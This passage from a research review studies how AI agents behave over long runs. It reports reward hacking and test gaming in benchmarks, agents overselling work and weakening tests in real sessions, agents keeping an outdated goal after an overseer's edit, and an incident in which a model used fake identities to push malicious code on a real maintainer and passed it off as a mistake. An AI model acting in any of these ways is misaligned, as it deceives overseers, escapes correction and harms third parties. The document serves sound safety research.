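Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement from the code it has written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing folder" may appear only in the conversation. The loss is easy to miss because benchmarks usually score the finished product.

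Wang and colleagues report that summaries kept 17% of constraints on average, far below 81%. They mostly tested smaller models and inserted the constraints into long histories about other things. Their constraints also didn't include the task's goal, which summaries tend to keep.

In Chen's test, compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Part of the reason is simple. Suppose an agent never breaks a rule it can see. If a summary keeps the rule with probability $s$, and the agent would break it with probability $f$ in its absence, the violation rate after compaction is

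$$(1-s)f.$$

With $s$ at 0.3, an $f$ of 0.7 gives 49% and an $f$ of 0.1 gives 7%. The gap can therefore arise even if summaries omit both kinds of rule equally often. A model doesn't learn from training that a particular company sends status reports through one channel and not another, so $f$ is high for that rule. For a rule against disclosing private data, $f$ is low because training has already made the model reluctant to disclose it, and compaction doesn't alter the weights.

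The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was stored. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, but it increased them by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in the agent's memory.

Trained values can also override local rules when no compaction has occurred. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted moving away from those values. Agents tended to violate instructions more as a run went on, particularly when code comments contained arguments for the trained value.

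### Keeping rules outside the summary

Rule pinning stores rules separately and puts them back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main test, it reduced violations to zero in all seven models, using about 47 tokens each time. Agents completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

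The rules still have to be identified, and Wang and colleagues used a small model to do this. It read each user message and added any constraints to a list. The list included more than 90% of the constraints, and adding it to the summary raised compliance on two-choice questions from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated clearly enough to copy. It also has to allow for legitimate changes, and a model can't always tell which changes are legitimate. When a message falsely claimed to be an operator's update, three models broke the pinned rule in 17% of runs. Adding a warning that conversation text could not override the rule lowered the rate to 10%.

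A rule can also lose influence between compactions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tracked compliance over 25 turns with the rules still in the context. Compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25 in a Mistral model, and from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5. The title overstates the pattern, because models kept following most of the other prohibitions as well as most of the required actions. One possible reason for the difference is that each required action leaves an example in the context for the model to follow, whereas obeying a prohibition often adds no such example.

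### Notes for later sessions

Agents can also write notes for future sessions, which start without the old conversation. Such notes usually record useful methods, but they may carry other things forward. (Compaction didn't reliably remove persona drift either.)

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall and Nguyen, 2026) describes 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document. A manager accepted the work quickly in half the sessions, and in the rest rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. Agents whose work was repeatedly rejected then expressed slightly more doubt about the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shift was about 2% to 5% of a seven-point scale, or at most about 0.3 points. The effect on Claude was medium to large by a standard statistical measure, but that is because its answers varied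 so little between sessions.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports a follow-up of 320 sessions in which agents wrote notes to future instances of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the work. On average, agents that read notes from the repetitive sessions still showed the shift. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. In one note, Gemini warned of arbitrary rules, then advised its reader to "simply execute the task as given".

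This is early evidence that a note can carry an attitude from one session to another, but it doesn't show that the agents worked differently as a result. The study measured opinions in a survey, and some agents showed signs of knowing they were being tested. Hall and Nguyen accept that the models may have been playing the part of a frustrated worker. The instructions also asked for whatever the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites reflections that an ordinary file of working methods might not contain. A developer could check for the problem by giving some new agents the full notes and others the notes without the comments on working conditions, then comparing what they do.

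### Agents that never drift

An agent that holds firmly to its goal is safer only if the goal is good. Menon and colleagues point out that the risk from deception and manipulation is currently limited because agents cannot pursue a goal steadily over long contexts. An agent without this weakness could carry out a harmful plan for longer and might also resist correction. Arike and colleagues also note that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, becomes more dangerous if the model can sustain it over a long run.

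The hospital simulation shows how an agent can get a low drift score by behaving badly. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that adhered perfectly to its goal would treat an insured patient with a minor complaint before an uninsured patient in critical condition. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted or, better, one that openly refused the goal at the start.

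Developers need agents that ignore pressure from people without authority but accept changes from people who have it. Menon and colleagues tested something close to the second requirement. After agents had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers edited the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. No message announced the edit, so they may not have noticed it, but the person who made it would still have lost control of the agent. Imitation of past behaviour, which spreads drift from a weaker agent, can also make an outdated goal hard to replace.

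Drift would also be a poor safeguard against a harmful goal acquired in training. Compaction can erase a company's rules from the context without changing the model's weights, and trained values can pull an agent away from its instructions. Arike and colleagues tested only goals stated in prompts, so we still don't know how well a trained goal would survive a long run. If it lasted as well as trained safety norms appear to, the agent would lose the developer's instructions sooner than the harmful goal.

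## Shortcuts and unauthorised actions in long agent runs

An agent can also keep its assigned goal throughout a run but pursue it in a way nobody intended. Suppose the museum's agent has to compare 900 catalogue entries with photographs, and a program counts the entries the agent marks as checked. From entry 500 onwards, the agent marks entries without opening the photographs. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

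A longer job gives the agent more chances to take a shortcut, so it is more likely to take at least one even if its behaviour stays the same. Later entries may also be harder to compare, or the agent may have no way to check its answers for them. The agent's own behaviour has changed only if it takes more shortcuts on later entries that are as hard, and as easy to check, as the earlier ones.

### Harder work and missing checks

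*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data and tracing a fault through log files. Every task had an honest solution, but the models could also take shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file meant for the grader. In one part of the study, the tasks formed chains of one to seven steps, each needing the output of the one before.

Few models took shortcuts in chains of one or two steps. The rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five, then levelled off or fell slightly. At five steps the average was 8.1%, or about five of 65 chains. Each model ran only five chains at each length, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

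A constant risk of 1.7% per step would also give 8.1% at five steps, but the total would rise steadily from 3.3% at two steps to 11% at seven, with no jump. Thaman attributes the observed jump to the task design. Agents can check their own results in the first four steps, but the fifth is the first that the grader scores on data or criteria they can't see. Researchers could separate the effect of chain length from that of the uncheckable step by moving that step to second place, or by building chains of seven checkable steps.

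Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but with the same shortcuts available. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on these. This looks like an effect of difficulty, but the harder tasks were also longer. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard tasks. If the risk per call stayed the same, a rate of $p$ on the standard tasks would become

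$$1-(1-p)^{23/12}$$

on the hard ones. The table compares this prediction with the results for five of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks, predicted from extra calls alone | Hard tasks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

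The extra calls could account for the whole increase in the models that already took many shortcuts, but not in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the rates for those two are based on very few cases. The prediction also assumes that every call is a new opportunity to take a shortcut. If a file with the answer is visible from the start, extra calls add fewer opportunities, and difficulty explains more of the increase.

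In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put agents in text games with a file system, where they planted shortcuts whose use software could detect with certainty. They made Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word, harder by allowing fewer guesses, so harder games were no longer than easy ones. Across three games and five models, agents mostly took more shortcuts as difficulty increased. This is good evidence that difficulty has an effect separate from that of run length, though each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs.

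Training and the environment affected shortcut-taking more than chain length did. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of Thaman's tests, while R1-Zero, which was trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. Their training also differs in other ways. Restricting file access and tightening the checks cut the average shortcut rate across models from 6.5% to 0.8%. The task success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models apparently did not need shortcuts for most of the work.

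### Larger programs with thinner tests

Length can also refer to the size of what an agent has to build. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 programs from written specifications. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest was an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a user would. The benchmark's measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

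$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. A gap of 100 points means the program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. A single run can set the maximum, but the 90th percentile of the gap also rose, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The fit was loose ($R^2=0.21$). That trend implies a rise of about 26 points from the average short program (5,100 lines) to the average long one (45,600 lines), a third of the 79-point rise in the maximum.

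The longer programs also had far fewer tests for their length. Short programs had 53 visible tests on average, or about ten per 1,000 lines, while long ones had 54, or about one per 1,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests. Researchers could check whether length matters apart from this by writing ten times as many visible tests for the long programs and seeing how much of the gap remains.

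A gap also doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut. An agent might write every feature in good faith but fail to make them work together, and its program would then pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of ability is part of the explanation. But in Thaman's study, which recorded shortcuts directly, o3 had among the highest rates of both shortcuts and success. Some of the *SpecBench* programs were also much harder to explain as honest failures. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything.

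Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap as agents repeatedly revised one program, with the task and tests unchanged. For the agents Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in later rounds, and the largest gaps often did too. This is closer to a test of change within a run, but the gap can widen even as the program improves. If the visible score rises from 40% to 95% and the hidden score from 30% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 to 35 points, although the program passes twice as many hidden tests. Counting the new shortcuts in each round would show more directly whether the agent was becoming more likely to take them.

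### Attempts in runs of several hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 software projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. Each of 13 combinations of model and harness attempted every project five times, for 1,300 runs. The runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, most of them earlier text that the harness resent to the model.

An analysis aided by a model acting as judge found that agents took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted work containing one in 10.2%. About three-quarters of the agents that began an exploit therefore submitted one. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions, so none earned any reward. The true rates may be higher, because the count would have missed exploits that left no trace.

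These figures don't show how the rate depends on length, since the benchmark has no short projects for comparison. The rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for nearly three-quarters of all submitted exploits, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models the researchers tested.

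Reward hacking also varied with the harness. In a sample of failed runs, it accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with a harness called Terminus 2, but 24% with Codex. GPT-5.5's runs were much shorter with Terminus 2, using a median of 0.4 million tokens compared with 4.8 million with Codex. If longer runs simply led to more reward hacking, the share would have been higher with Codex.

However, shortcuts can make runs shorter. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent copied the answer in two tool calls, while the honest solution took about eight. Sorting runs by length could therefore make long runs look more honest, because runs with shortcuts would tend to fall among the short ones. It would be better to sort runs by the amount of work the task requires, which the agent can't change.

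### After the first shortcut

An agent that takes one shortcut may be more likely to take another. To study this, Roth and colleagues had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row while keeping the earlier games in context. The agents could find and open a file containing the answer to each game. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such series. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the file in this set-up.

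The three models often played several games before first opening the file, but then almost always opened it again in later games. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive" and point out that a model is unlikely to open the file game after game by accident.

The first hack might make the model more willing to hack, as the word "addictive" suggests. The model has also learned where the file is, which would make the second hack easier even if its willingness had not changed. In some series, the model might also have been inclined towards hacking from the start, because of random differences in how it first approached the game.

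A fixed inclination to hack can't by itself explain the results. Suppose the model hacks 90% of games from the start in half of the series and never hacks in the other half. After a first hack, the chance of hacking the next game is 90%, twice the overall rate of 45%, even though no hack has influenced another. But only one in 1,000 of the inclined series would reach the fourth game without a hack. Since first hacks often came later than the first game, something must have changed during the series. Finding the file is the obvious candidate, because even a model willing to hack from the start couldn't use the file until it found it.

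The overall hack rate is a poor baseline for the same reason. It includes games played before the model found the file and series in which the model never found it, so the rate after a first hack would be higher than the overall rate under all three explanations.

An experiment could separate them by editing the history. Researchers would save each series after three honest games and make many copies. They would leave some copies unchanged. To the others, they would add an ordinary directory listing that shows the file's location, a game in which the model used the file, or both. In copies with only the added game, they would move the file so that the history didn't reveal its current location. They would then count how often the model tried to find or open the file in the next game.

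| Added to the history | If the first hack changes behaviour | If only the location matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Few attempts | Few attempts |
| The file's location | Few attempts | Many attempts |
| A hack, after which the file moved | Many attempts | Few attempts |
| A hack, with the file still in place | Many attempts | Many attempts |

A lasting inclination would instead appear as a difference between the saved series. Copies of some would hack often and copies of others rarely, whatever the researchers had added. (A past hack also reveals that an answer file exists, so every version of the history would need to mention that.)

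The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If only the file's location matters, moving it would stop the behaviour for a while. If the first hack changes the agent's later behaviour, a developer would have to remove that hack from the context or restart the agent. If some runs are inclined to hack from the start, ending a run at its first hack would make sense.

Whatever the cause, misconduct can grow faster than the length of the run. If a model finds the file in game four and uses it in every game from then on, a three-game series contains no hacks and a ten-game series contains seven.

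The basic instructions for Wordle did not forbid opening other files, so it's uncertain how far this applies to agents given clear rules. In separate single-game tests, explicitly banning hacking made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

### Rates in everyday coding

Benchmarks that plant shortcuts or set extremely hard projects can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which studies AI systems. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric for two kinds of behaviour, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means making false or misleading statements about the work, such as reporting that a set of tests is finished after deleting one that didn't work. Monitor evasion means weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission.

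| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The often-quoted figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both sources, the rate is closer to 1%. The two groups may differ in users, tasks and models, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

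These rates count only "severe" behaviour, meaning behaviour that was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code directly into a live product. This definition could itself raise the rates for long sessions, since the agent has more time to persist in misbehaviour or to reach a point where it can do serious damage.

Zhang's headline rates are per session, with no breakdown by session length, so they are compatible with a constant, rising or falling risk at each step. If the typical public session has a 1.9% risk of severe monitor evasion and the risk per step is constant, a session ten times as long would have a risk of about 17%. If most of the risk comes at the end, when the agent reports on its work, the longer session might be only slightly riskier than the short one.

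To help settle this, researchers could mark each point in the same transcripts where an agent had a chance to mislead the user or weaken a check, then compare how often it did so early and late in sessions. They would also need to control for task difficulty, since failing tests both lengthen a session and give the agent a reason to weaken those tests.

### Escalation in a cybersecurity test

The clearest published case of misconduct developing over a long run comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI was testing whether models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models. Agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

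Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs (21%). AISI found no resulting harm.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were far from independent. The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model would act like this in an independent run.

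XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the later analyses by Anthropic and AISI, describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried to solve the exercise by permitted means and failed. It then wrongly treated an unrelated open-source project as part of the exercise and proposed a malicious change to its code. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 presented the code as an honest mistake and tried again. It stopped only when it reached its token limit.

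The agent's actions escalated, but that doesn't establish that it became more willing to break rules. An agent willing to use any method from the start would leave the same record if it tried the simplest ones first. A longer run would still matter, because it would let such an agent get through the permitted methods and reach the forbidden ones.

The task itself also contributed to unauthorised behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. According to UK AISI, the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

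According to XenoSpectrum's account of the analyses, attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. Their persistence is ambiguous in the same way as the repeated hacks in Wordle. Starting an attack may commit an agent to it, or the agents that start may be the ones that had already dismissed the harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran an experiment that partly separates these. They took the serious run up to just before the agent proposed the malicious change, compacted its history into a summary, and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

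With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%). Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said doing so would harm real people.

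The model carried on without its full history in context, which the summary had replaced. Ignorance of the harm can't fully explain the attacks either. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. But they did not test this explanation, and answering a question differs from continuing a task in several ways besides length.

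The summary also described a plan already under way. To measure the effect of that plan, researchers could add the same evidence earlier, before the agent had chosen the project as a target. If the model then attacked much less often, its earlier steps would partly explain why it continued. If it attacked just as often, the task or the model's training would be the more likely cause.

The replays also show that an agent's restraint at one point may not last. In some of them, a model dropped its plan to attack one target after considering the harm, then attacked the maintainer. A longer run can give a model many more opportunities to cause harm.
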